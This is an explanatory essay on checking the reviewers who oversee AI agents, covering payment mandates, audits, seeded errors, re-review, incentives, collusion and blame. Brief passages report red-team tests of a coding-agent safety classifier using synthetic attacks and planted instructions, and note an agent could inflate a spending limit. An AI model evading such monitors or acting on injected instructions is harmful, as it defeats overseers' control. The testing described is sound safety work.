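An outside merchant can't see a company's approval log, so it needs other proof that an agent's purchase is authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in 2025, provides this proof through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that secret key and that the text hasn't changed since it was signed.

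AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two mandates for each purchase. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The merchant signs the basket of items and prices, and both mandates contain a digest of the basket, which exposes any later change to it.

What the user signs depends on whether she is there at the time.

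| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | The exact basket and payment | Limits on what the agent may buy and pay |
| Who signs the final mandates | The user | The agent, with its own key |
| What her approval fixes | Items, price and payment | The limits and which agent may use them |

Suppose the shop's manager wants $600 of packing boxes but will be travelling when they come into stock. She signs a mandate that sets the limit, and the agent later signs for a particular basket. The merchant checks the basket against her limits, using ordinary software instead of a language model. AP2 recommends that her mandate expire as soon as the task allows. It also forbids the agent to present the same authority for a second basket unless it has been told that the first was rejected. The agent can still choose boxes that are within her limits but don't fit the machines.

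AP2's design is still changing. PayPal describes an earlier version with a cart mandate, signed by both merchant and user, and an intent mandate for purchases made while the user is absent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for secure sign-in, announced on 28 April 2026 that Google had donated AP2 to it (PPC Land, 2026). The Alliance says a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now developing specifications from AP2 and a contribution by Mastercard. According to another FIDO Alliance notice, version 0.2, released alongside the donation, added payments made while the user is absent.

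AP2 requires ordinary software, not a language model, to run the screen where the user gives her consent, so the agent can't describe a $6,000 order to her as a $600 one. But the agent drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't define how it works out what she wants. If the agent writes a limit of $6,000 and she signs without reading, a $6,000 basket will pass every later check of her spending limit.

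A product manager at Yubico, which sells hardware security keys, argues in TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* that touching such a key provides "cryptographic proof of human intent". The signature is good evidence that somebody who held the key approved that particular request, which is valuable against a thief who has stolen a password. But it can't prove that the person read the screen, so it doesn't prove intent. If Anthropic's testers had approved commands by touching a key, the 910 who let a dangerous command through would each have produced a valid signature.

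AP2's official documentation lists accountability for fraudulent or incorrect purchases among the problems the protocol is meant to address. The mandates and receipts can show what the manager authorised and what the merchant charged. The specification leaves dispute handling to others, so even if all the signatures are valid, they don't determine who should bear the loss on a purchase of useless boxes.

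### How auditors test a manager's review

American auditors have long had to decide how much to rely on a signature. Many companies use management review controls, in which a manager examines a report, such as a list of the month's payments to suppliers, and investigates anything unexpected. Auditors of larger US public companies must give an opinion on whether such controls work, and the companies' top executives must certify the controls.

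The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for those audits, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. An auditor first asks whether the review would catch a significant error if a competent person with enough authority carried it out as planned. She then looks for evidence that such a person did carry it out. Asking the manager is not enough, so she may also watch the review, inspect the documents it produced or repeat it herself. In a 2013 practice alert, PCAOB staff warned that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective.

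How well the review works depends largely on its precision, meaning how small an error it would reliably detect. Suppose the shop budgets $400,000 a month for suppliers, and the manager investigates only if the total differs from the budget by more than 5 per cent, or $20,000. A second payment of the $11,520 tank invoice could go unnoticed, and an underpayment elsewhere could offset it in the total. Errors just under $20,000 could recur every month and cost the shop nearly $240,000 in a year. If she instead compared the figures supplier by supplier and investigated any difference above $2,000, she would probably find the duplicate.

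The auditor therefore wants to know where the manager's expectation came from, what difference made her investigate, and how she resolved it. A useful file might record that she noticed an unexpected $11,520, asked the warehouse whether a second delivery had arrived, learned that it hadn't, and recovered the money. A signed report with no questions on it might mean nothing was wrong that month, or that the manager never opened it. The auditor can investigate which by checking the same report for differences that should have prompted a question.

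The auditor also tests the report itself. This matters more when an agent prepares the report, because a manager can't question a payment that the agent left out. Someone has to compare the report with the bank's records, and the agent should not be able to change the query that selects the payments. The agent may also offer an explanation for each difference, such as "supplier raised its prices in May". A manager who accepts that explanation without checking the supplier's contract is letting the agent investigate its own payments.

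The same questions about precision and evidence would apply to an AI reviewer. A company can also change a model or its instructions overnight, so a test of the reviewer in March is weak evidence about how it worked in October. A person's judgement can change during a year too, but an update can alter the review of every payment at once. The company should record which version reviewed each payment and test the reviewer again after a change.

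## How reviewers are themselves checked

An auditor might repeat one manager's review of a month's payments, but a shop whose supervisor decides 50 refund requests a day needs to check regularly how many bad ones she approves. It can plant bad requests in her queue, have someone else decide some of her cases again, wait to see how her decisions turn out, or watch how she works. She can score better than she deserves on any of these checks, especially once she knows how they work.

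### Seeded errors at airports

A seeded error is a known bad item placed among real ones to test whether a reviewer catches it. Airports have used them for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to introduce threat image projection, a system that adds fake images of guns and other threats to the X-rays that security screeners inspect. Officials hoped the fakes would make screeners more diligent.

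*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected images. The software was set to add a fake image of a bomb, gun or other prohibited item to the X-rays of 2.9 per cent of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and immediately learned whether it was fake. If it was, she had to inspect the same bag again without the fake. The system recorded each fake she overlooked as a miss.

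The fakes also help screeners stay alert by making threats appear more often, so a catch rate recorded with a fake in every 35th bag may be higher than the rate at a checkpoint with no fakes.

Buser and colleagues compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 per cent of those items on average, and those who scored higher on the fakes caught more of the real items. A score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of passing a covert test by nearly half, which would take an average screener from 79 per cent to about 85. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats get through.

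One reason may be that many of the fake images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta and colleagues, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had chosen the images, 34 per cent looked unrealistic in some way. For example, an object might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it. Screeners could learn to look for clumsy image editing instead of weapons.

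They may also come to recognise images they have seen before. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the catch rate for fakes rose over the four years, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiarity.

They also could not calculate a false alarm rate, because the system gave only a total for the real bags that screeners had rejected, and many of those contained ordinary violations such as large bottles of liquid.

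### Seeding a refund queue

The shop could make a seeded refund by copying a real one that went wrong and changing the name and order number. The payment program has to identify the seed and block payment, even if the supervisor approves it. The seeds shouldn't stand out by arriving every Monday at nine or coming from customers with no history. The shop should also plant some refunds that look suspicious but are fine, so that the supervisor can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

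To estimate a catch rate d to within a margin m, with 95 per cent confidence, the shop needs about

n = 1.96² × d(1 − d) / m²

seeds. The number is largest when d is 50 per cent. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that gives 96 seeds, and halving the margin takes four times as many. If the shop seeds 2 per cent of the supervisor's 50 daily refunds, she sees one seed a day, and the estimate takes about 19 working weeks. An average over 19 weeks could hide a supervisor who is sharp in the morning and misses most bad refunds after lunch.

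Comparing several reviewers can take even longer. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. They cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication and 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. The table shows how many fakes each screener had to see.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year |
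|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The figures follow a standard formula. If a test with reliability r₁ becomes k times as long, its reliability rises to

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁).

Increasing the number of fakes from 93 to 159 makes the test 1.71 times as long and raises its reliability from 0.7 to 0.8. The number of fakes required doubled over the four years because, by the end, most screeners were catching nearly all of them, which left few differences between screeners to measure. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average catch rate approaches 90 per cent.

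At one seed a day, a company would need 32 to 65 working weeks to reach a reliability of 0.8 if its reviewers differed as much as the screeners did, so it shouldn't discipline anyone over a bad month. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed seeds to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

Reviewers may adapt by warning one another about the seeds, or by learning to catch only the kinds of error the company plants. If every seed has the wrong amount, the supervisor will learn to check amounts. She may also relax after finding the day's seed, as a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake.

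### Blind re-review

In re-review, a second reviewer independently examines a sample of the first reviewer's decisions. The re-review is blind if the second reviewer doesn't know what the first one decided, which prevents anchoring. Because the cases are real, re-review can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant as tests.

If a manager re-examines n of the supervisor's approvals and finds no errors, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among her approvals is below about 3/n. This limit approximates the error rate p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The earlier figure of 299 clean results for ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent comes from the same equation.

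If 1 per cent of the agent's proposals are bad and the supervisor approves everything unread, only 1 per cent of her approvals will be bad. So 300 clean approvals are barely enough to distinguish her from someone who isn't reading at all. Showing that she catches at least 80 per cent of bad refunds would mean showing that no more than 0.2 per cent of her approvals are bad, which takes about 1,500 clean approvals. Even a supervisor who caught exactly 80 per cent would produce 1,500 in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. When real errors are rare, measuring a catch rate with seeds takes much less work.

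The 3/n rule also assumes that the manager notices every error. If she notices only a third, as the physicians did with faulty drafts, the limit becomes 9/n, or 3 per cent after 300 approvals in which she found no error. She should re-examine some rejections too, or she won't learn how many honest customers the supervisor has turned away.

A supervisor who knows that the manager re-examines every refund above $1,000 can review only those carefully. A legal commentary on agentic AI published by Mondaq therefore recommends random samples that bypass the normal review queue, and audits for cases where the agent got the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a second reviewer who checked only whether the coffee machine customer qualified for a refund would have missed the wrong 60-day limit in the agent's draft.

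### Estimating what both reviewers missed

When two reviewers examine all the same items, the overlap between the bad items each one finds gives a rough estimate of how many bad items there are in total. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. For example, they mark the fish they catch in a lake, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. If a tenth is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

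If the first reviewer catches n₁ bad items, the second catches n₂, and both catch m of the same ones, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, people caught 143 and the classifier caught 937, including 137 that both caught. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives an estimate of about 978 dangerous commands in total (143 × 937 / 137). The actual total was 1,053.

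The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the reviewers' catches are independent, but their catches overlapped more than chance predicts. They shared 137 catches, while independent reviewers would have shared about 127.

The 7 per cent error in the total is much larger as a share of the commands that both reviewers missed. The pair caught 943 commands, so an estimated total of 978 implies that 35 got past both, when the real number was 110. A company that used the formula to decide whether it needed a third check would have underestimated the number of missed commands by more than two-thirds.

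The shop could still use capture-recapture to estimate a likely minimum, as long as someone confirms that each rejected refund was bad. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers look for different things. If the supervisor concentrates on card numbers and the manager on amounts, they will catch few of the same refunds, and the formula will give a large number of undiscovered errors. The estimate will be too low if the manager can see the supervisor's decisions and copies them.

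### Comparing decisions with later outcomes

Later events sometimes show whether the supervisor was right. For example, a customer may dispute a payment, a returned parcel may turn out to be empty, or the bank's records may not match the shop's. These outcomes don't depend on a second reviewer's judgement, and they show how much a mistake cost.

Catch rates based on discovered mistakes can make a reviewer look better than she is, because some mistakes never come to light. Customers who are refunded too much, for example, have little reason to complain. Suppose a shop supervisor stops 14 of 100 bad refunds and approves the other 86. If the shop later discovers half of the 86, it will count 43 misses and calculate a catch rate of 14 out of 57, or about 25 per cent, when the true rate is 14 per cent.

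Rejected refunds are harder to judge because the shop never sees what would have happened if it had paid. A supervisor whose bonus depends on preventing losses can protect that bonus by rejecting every doubtful request, since the loss figures don't include honest customers who give up. For small refunds, the shop could pay a few of the rejected requests, chosen at random, and see how many customers return the goods as promised. It shouldn't test rejected emails this way if sending them would disclose private information.

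The outcome of a refund doesn't always show whether the supervisor made a good decision. She may have approved a careful forgery that nobody could have recognised, or approved 100 valid refunds without reading any of them. The shop needs to know what information she had at the time. It also has to allow for delay, because a dispute that arrives three months after an approval is evidence of how she worked then.

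### Signs in the reviewer's behaviour

Behavioural signs are available immediately and cover every decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether approvals are getting faster and whether review time increases with the complexity of the agent's work. A supervisor who spends eight seconds each on a $40 filter and a $4,000 order of machines is probably not reading the second request closely enough. Another sign is that she disagrees with the agent less and less often.

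Both signs have innocent explanations. She may have become quicker with practice, and the agent may have improved. Some inattention may not affect the timings at all, as the circuit board experiment suggested. A company can use these signs to decide when to plant more seeds, but they don't measure the catch rate.

A supervisor who knows that the software counts opened documents can open each one and close it without reading it. She has more reason to do this if the company uses the count to evaluate her performance.

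Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking whether the agent's requests become more confidently worded or easier to skim as its reviewer gets tired. They present this as a new idea and report no test of it.

### Testing an AI reviewer

Seeded errors suit AI reviewers because each test is cheap. Wu and colleagues reported a typical model fee of two cents a review. At that price, testing an AI reviewer with 9,604 seeded errors would cost about $190, enough to estimate its catch rate to within one percentage point. Testing the supervisor with 96 seeded errors would take nearly $100 of her time and estimate her catch rate to within ten percentage points.

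The main danger is that the developer tunes the reviewer to the test, so a tester can keep some cases secret. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did so in a two-week trial of auto mode in 2026. According to Anthropic, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared a set of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

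On those held-out attacks, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set, but if that rate also began at 12 per cent, it would have fallen to about 7.8 per cent (half of 12, plus 2 per cent of 88). The classifier therefore seems to have improved on new attacks too, though perhaps slightly less than the combined figure suggests. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 per cent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

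Anthropic says it "worked with" Apollo but doesn't say who commissioned or paid for the trial. It did commission a separate evaluation from the company Trajectory Labs, which tested whether 72 planted instructions, each tried ten times, could mislead coding agents. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

Each of the 72 planted instructions was tried ten times, and attempts with the same instruction are not independent tests. If each instruction counts only once, clean results on all 72 would put the success rate below about 4 per cent by the 3/n rule. Counting all 720 attempts separately would lower that limit to about 0.4 per cent.

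The result is also weak evidence about the reviewer. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no bad actions to catch. A test of a reviewer needs enough bad actions to reach it.

### Giving a reviewer a reason to look

Seeded test cases can motivate a human reviewer as well as measure her work. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes a monitor responsible for monitoring, even when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what she finds.

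Rahman's 2010 draft explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one without counting. A bonus for reporting no mismatch has the same flaw, and a fixed wage gives him no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he can't be sure of his wage without counting.

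For the shop, let s be the share of refunds that are seeds, g the increase in the supervisor's catch rate when she takes care, and k the cost to her of taking care over one refund. A reward R for each seed she catches makes care worthwhile if

s × g × R ≥ k.

If 2 per cent of refunds are seeds, and taking care costs the reviewer $0.50 per refund but raises her catch rate by 70 percentage points, the reward for each seed she catches must be at least $0.50 / (0.02 × 0.7), or about $36, to make care worthwhile. If 4 per cent are seeds, about $18 is enough.

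A reward for catches alone would backfire, though, because the supervisor could catch every seed by rejecting every refund unread, and would earn an average of 72 cents a refund. If she reviewed carefully and caught 80 per cent of the seeds, she would earn an average of 58 cents, less 50 cents' worth of effort.

Rahman's contract avoids this by also paying for correct approvals. In his main example, looking takes one unit of effort and always reveals the truth. If μ is the share of cases without a planted problem, the monitor receives 1/μ for correctly reporting that all is well and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting a planted problem. If 2 per cent of refunds are planted and the effort of looking is worth 50 cents, a supervisor receives about 51 cents for approving a good refund and $25 for catching a planted one. If she looks, she earns $1 on average, less the 50 cents of effort. If she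 approves everything or rejects everything, she earns 50 cents on average with no effort. She therefore does equally well either way, and slightly larger payments would make her better off looking.

This result is theoretical. Few shops would pay reviewers this way, and a reviewer might resent an employer who keeps trying to trick her. But the result does explain why very rare seeds are a poor incentive. If only one refund in 1,000 were a seed, the payment for catching it would have to be $500. An AI reviewer earns no wages, so seeds can measure its work but can't motivate it in this way.

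### When the reviewer and the reviewed cooperate

Rahman acknowledges that his contract fails if people share the secret of which refunds are seeds. If the employee who plants them tells the supervisor, she can collect the rewards without reading anything else. Rahman describes changes to the payments that remove the reason to share this information for free, but they can't stop the supervisor from buying it.

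Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) is a standard work on this problem. In an example from the 1985 draft, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's parts and reports the faulty ones to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the engineer, she can pay the engineer a fixed wage, since he gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward him, the two may be better off hiding the faults and sharing the benefit. In the most extreme version, the engineer's reports are worthless and the owner shouldn't hire him.

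The reward needn't be money, because people who work together for years can trade favours. Tirole cites a sociologist's finding that foremen in France's state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. He argues this is one reason organisations use consultants and civil servants who move between posts. They may know less about the work, but they have had less time to exchange favours with the people they check.

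*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model by distinguishing reviewers who collude by misreporting what they find from those who collude by agreeing not to look. Seeds should expose a supervisor who has stopped looking, because she will miss them too, but they won't expose one who catches every seed and still approves a false refund for her friend in the warehouse. The shop needs a stock count, or a second review by someone outside the friendship, to find that refund.

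### Whether the chain of reviewers has to end

If a manager checks the supervisor, someone may have to check the manager, and so on. Suppose each level re-examines 5 per cent of the decisions made by the level below. Out of 10,000 decisions by the supervisor, the manager re-examines 500, an auditor re-examines 25 of the manager's, and a director re-examines one or two of the auditor's. Even an endless chain would add only

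0.05 + 0.05² + 0.05³ + … = 0.05 / 0.95,

or about 5.3 per cent, to the work. Cost is therefore not the main obstacle, though the higher levels learn very little. An auditor who found all 25 decisions correct could rule out only an error rate above about 12 per cent.

Shared blind spots are harder to overcome. Suppose 30 of 100 bad refunds go to a changed card that the approval screen doesn't show. Even if every level re-examined every refund and caught half of the remaining visible errors, the total caught would approach 70 but never exceed it. Adding one reviewer with access to the card's history would help more than adding any number of reviewers without it.

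Shared incentives can also make the chain fail. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models monitors who care only about money and can make secret deals with the person they investigate. A monitor will report a wrongdoer instead of taking a bribe only if the reward is at least as large as the punishment the wrongdoer would pay to avoid. But a large reward also tempts the monitor to invent accusations, so the punishment for a false accusation must be larger still. The next monitor then needs a reward at least as large as that punishment.

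Suppose each monitor in a chain checks the one before, and a false accuser has an 80 per cent chance of being punished. If the first monitor's reward is $100, the punishment for a false accusation must be at least $125, and so must the second monitor's reward. By the 11th monitor the reward has passed $930, and by the 31st it has passed $80,000. Strulovici proves that honest investigation is impossible in such a chain if rewards are limited at all and monitors don't always detect wrongdoing. The proof assumes that nobody has ethical motives, and Strulovici concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically. A company may get more from one honest auditor than from several extra levels of review.

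In practice, companies stop the chain somewhere.

| Where the chain stops | Why it can stop there | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | The bank balance or a returned parcel settles the question | Some harm comes to light too late or never |
| Mutual checking | Everyone in a circle has someone checking them | The members protect one another |
| Outsiders with independent authority | They have less to gain from hiding errors | They know less about the work, and someone has to pay them |

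Outcomes, when available, are the best place to end the chain of reviewers checking reviewers, because no one has to trust another person's opinion. Seeded errors offer a similar advantage, since whoever plants an error knows the right answer without being a better judge than the supervisor. But this works only for errors that somebody thought to plant.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mutual checking in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* In his scheme, as Strulovici describes it, B monitors A, C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C. Strulovici objects that this invites collusion, because each person has indirect power over his own monitor. If a supervisor and a manager check each other, they can agree to report no problems. Putting two monitors at each level might make such deals harder, though the two would then have to agree on their findings.

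Outsiders are therefore the safer choice for decisions whose outcomes stay hidden. They need access to the original records and authority that doesn't depend on the people they examine. If the support director can end an auditor's contract over a critical report, the auditor has an incentive much like the supervisor's.

### Supervisory testing, internal audit and effective challenge

FINRA Rule 3120 requires a broker-dealer to appoint one or more principals to test its supervisory procedures, correct any that fall short, and report to senior management at least once a year. Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify annually that the firm has processes for testing and changing those procedures.

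Many large companies divide oversight into three lines. The people who run an operation manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors examine both groups' work and report to the board. In the shop, the supervisor would belong to the first line. A fraud specialist in the second line could plant the seeds, and an auditor in the third could check that the seeds were realistic and that someone acted on the results.

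In their 2011 guidance on the risks of financial models, American bank regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. They said this depended on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. In 2023 the legal scholar Johann Laux applied a similar idea to AI, which he called "institutionalised distrust". Drawing on democratic theory, he argued that institutions should expect human overseers to be fallible and build safeguards around them.

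Any of these arrangements can exist on paper without being carried out. Another legal commentary from Mondaq distinguishes between the control that a policy describes, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. For re-review, the control might be that a manager checks 5 per cent of approvals. The mechanism would be software that draws a random sample, hides the supervisor's decisions from the manager, and gives her enough time. The evidence would be her independent decisions and a record of what the shop did about each disagreement.

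If she re-examined 500 approvals and agreed with all of them, the shop should plant some known bad refunds in her sample too. If she found that the supervisor was missing most bad refunds, someone would need the authority to stop the agent from paying refunds until the shop had fixed the review.

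## Who answers for the review process

Suppose the manager finds on re-review that a $400 refund went to a thief. The thief had broken into a customer's account and replaced the card on it, and the supervisor approved a request that read "refund to card on file". The customer wants her money, the shop's director wants to know how it happened, and the supervisor is worried about her job.

### Doing, explaining and paying

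People use "responsible" for three things here. The first is the supervisor's duty to read the request and decide on it. The second is someone's duty to explain how the process worked and why it failed. The third is legal liability, which is whatever the law makes a person or company pay or suffer for the failure.

Responsibility for checking a decision, explaining a failure and compensating the customer can fall on different parties. The supervisor had to check the refund, but the head of support, as process owner, has to explain why the approval screen didn't show that the card had changed. The company has to compensate the customer for the loss because employers are generally liable to outsiders for mistakes employees make at work. It can't pass that liability to the agent, as Air Canada found when it tried to deny responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

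Disciplining the person responsible, compensating the customer and fixing the review process are separate tasks, and a company makes a mistake when it treats one as a substitute for another. Dismissing the supervisor doesn't fix the screen, and the shop can pay the customer $400 without anyone working out what to change.

### One failed refund

The shop normally refuses refunds to any card that wasn't used for the order. The employee who wrote its rules had added an exception for customers whose original card had expired, and the thief claimed that the original card had expired. Refunds under the exception went to the supervisor, whose screen didn't show that the card on file was one day old. She had 200 requests waiting that morning.

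| Who | What they decided | What they can stop | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (the supervisor) | To approve this refund | This refund | Reading what the screen showed and raising any doubts |
| Process owner (the head of support) | The supervisor's workload and what her screen shows | All refunds by the agent | Whether the review could work, and the explanation to the customer |
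| Author of the rules | The exception for expired cards | Refunds under that exception | Testing the exception against theft |
| Auditor | Which approvals to test | Nothing directly | Honest tests, reported to someone who can act |
| Executive | To let an agent pay refunds, and how much to spend on review | The whole project | Accepting the risk and acting on warnings |
| AI supplier | How the model works and when to update it | Its own service | What it promised and what it told the shop about the model |

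The table can't establish who was at fault, because that depends on what each person knew. If the screen had shown "card changed yesterday" in red and the supervisor had approved the refund in two seconds with nothing else waiting, much of the fault would be hers. With the screen as it was, more of the fault is the process owner's. If the auditor had reported in May that the screen hid card changes, and the executive had delayed fixing it to save money, the executive would be the most at fault.

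The supplier seems to have done nothing wrong, since the agent proposed a refund that the shop's own rules allowed. That would change if the supplier had updated the model without notice and the new version had started accepting any claim about an expired card.

In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." She holds a reviewer responsible only for the decision the reviewer can actually make. Another executive in the article says that a workflow with nobody's name on it shouldn't be running. These are opinions from people who sell business software, but they fit the refund case. Naming an owner helps only if she can act on her own authority. A head of support who needs the sales director's permission to suspend the agent isn't really the process owner,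 and the shop could check for this with a drill that times how long a suspension takes.

### When it is fair to blame the reviewer

It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible for a bad approval only if she had enough information to recognise the problem, enough time to look, the competence to judge it, and the authority to refuse. If she lacked any of these, someone else had already made the decision for her.

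The supervisor lacked the information because her screen didn't show the change of card. She probably lacked time as well. If a proper check takes two minutes, 200 refunds take six hours and 40 minutes. A supervisor with three hours for the job can check 90 of them and has to delay the other 110 or approve them unread.

Whether the supervisor is free to delay them depends on her authority. Mondaq contrasts a reviewer whose employer gives her time to disagree with one who is formally allowed to refuse but has to get through hundreds of cases that day. If the shop reprimands the supervisor for a backlog but never for a bad approval, she has less authority than the reject button suggests.

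These conditions could excuse too much, since almost any reviewer can say that she was busy. But a reviewer has some control over her conditions. She can tell the process owner that the queue is too long or that the screen leaves out the card's history. If she does and nothing changes, most of the responsibility for later misses moves to the owner. If she says nothing for a year and clicks through the queue, she shares that responsibility. So does a reviewer who lacks competence because she skipped the training.

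Judging the supervisor also requires comparing her with other people. About 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command they saw. If a similar share of supervisors would have approved the thief's refund, her mistake is weak evidence that she is worse at reviewing than they are, and her replacement would probably make the same mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

Companies may blame the reviewer even when the conditions aren't met. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can blame a failure on a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

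Elish's first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

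Elish accepts that the operators had made a serious mistake. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The clogged pipe that began the accident had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, the supervisor with "card on file" on her screen made the wrong decision partly because somebody else had decided what she would see.

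Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was partly to blame, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also faulted Uber for doing too little about inattentive drivers, a risk the company could have foreseen.

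A few famous accidents can show how an operator comes to be blamed, but not how often it happens. Office work also differs from these cases because a company usually has to compensate the customer whatever its supervisor did, so it can't avoid paying by blaming her. It can still blame her instead of explaining what went wrong, and she can lose her job.

### Green's objection to human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and finds two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the overseeing. Second, the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe and shift the blame from the officials and vendors who chose a system to the staff who operate it.

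In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the police chief criticized "sloppy" work. Green agrees that the investigators should have been more thorough. But the chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

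Green also finds a contradiction in the idea of oversight. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld one sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that never changes a decision. A shop supervisor faces the same difficulty, because the agent saves her no work if she must investigate every refund from scratch, but she can't fully check the agent's investigation if she relies on it.

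The difficulty is less severe for refunds than for sentencing. Comparing a card number with a payment record takes much less work than preparing the refund, so the supervisor can check some of the agent's work without repeating all of it. Another difference is that Green's research concerns algorithms that advise on matters like bail and welfare, where the right answer is often disputed.

Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight". An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A shop has no obvious equivalent of public approval, but it could refuse to launch its refund agent until the process owner had used seeded refunds to show that the supervisor catches enough bad ones.

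### What a named reviewer is good for

A defender of named reviewers can reply that people take more care when they know they'll have to answer for a decision. Some evidence for this comes from a simulated flight task that Linda Skitka and two co-authors reported in 2000. People made fewer automation-related errors if they expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance. Those who expected to account for other parts of the task didn't improve in the same way. A shop may therefore get more careful reviews if it asks its supervisor to justify a sample of her decisions rather than her backlog, because having to justify the backlog may lead her to review faster instead.

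Being careful doesn't make up for missing information, though. The supervisor may worry about having her name in the log, but she can't catch a change of card that the screen doesn't show.

The defender can also say that naming a person gives the people affected someone to challenge. If the agent refuses a customer a refund, she can explain that the photograph is on its way, or that the shop has confused her with someone else. This is a better argument than the one about care, because the customer often has facts that no log contains. It supports letting her appeal to someone who can reverse the decision. The shop could give appeals to someone other than the supervisor, who may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

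### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. A company might therefore add a reviewer so that its decisions are no longer "solely" automated. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch case note, reports that under European guidance the reviewer's part can't be merely symbolic, and she must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

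Four Uber drivers went to court in Amsterdam after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged them, and Uber said its risk team then investigated each case. The law firm De Clercq reports that two employees had to agree before an account was closed, and that a lower court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

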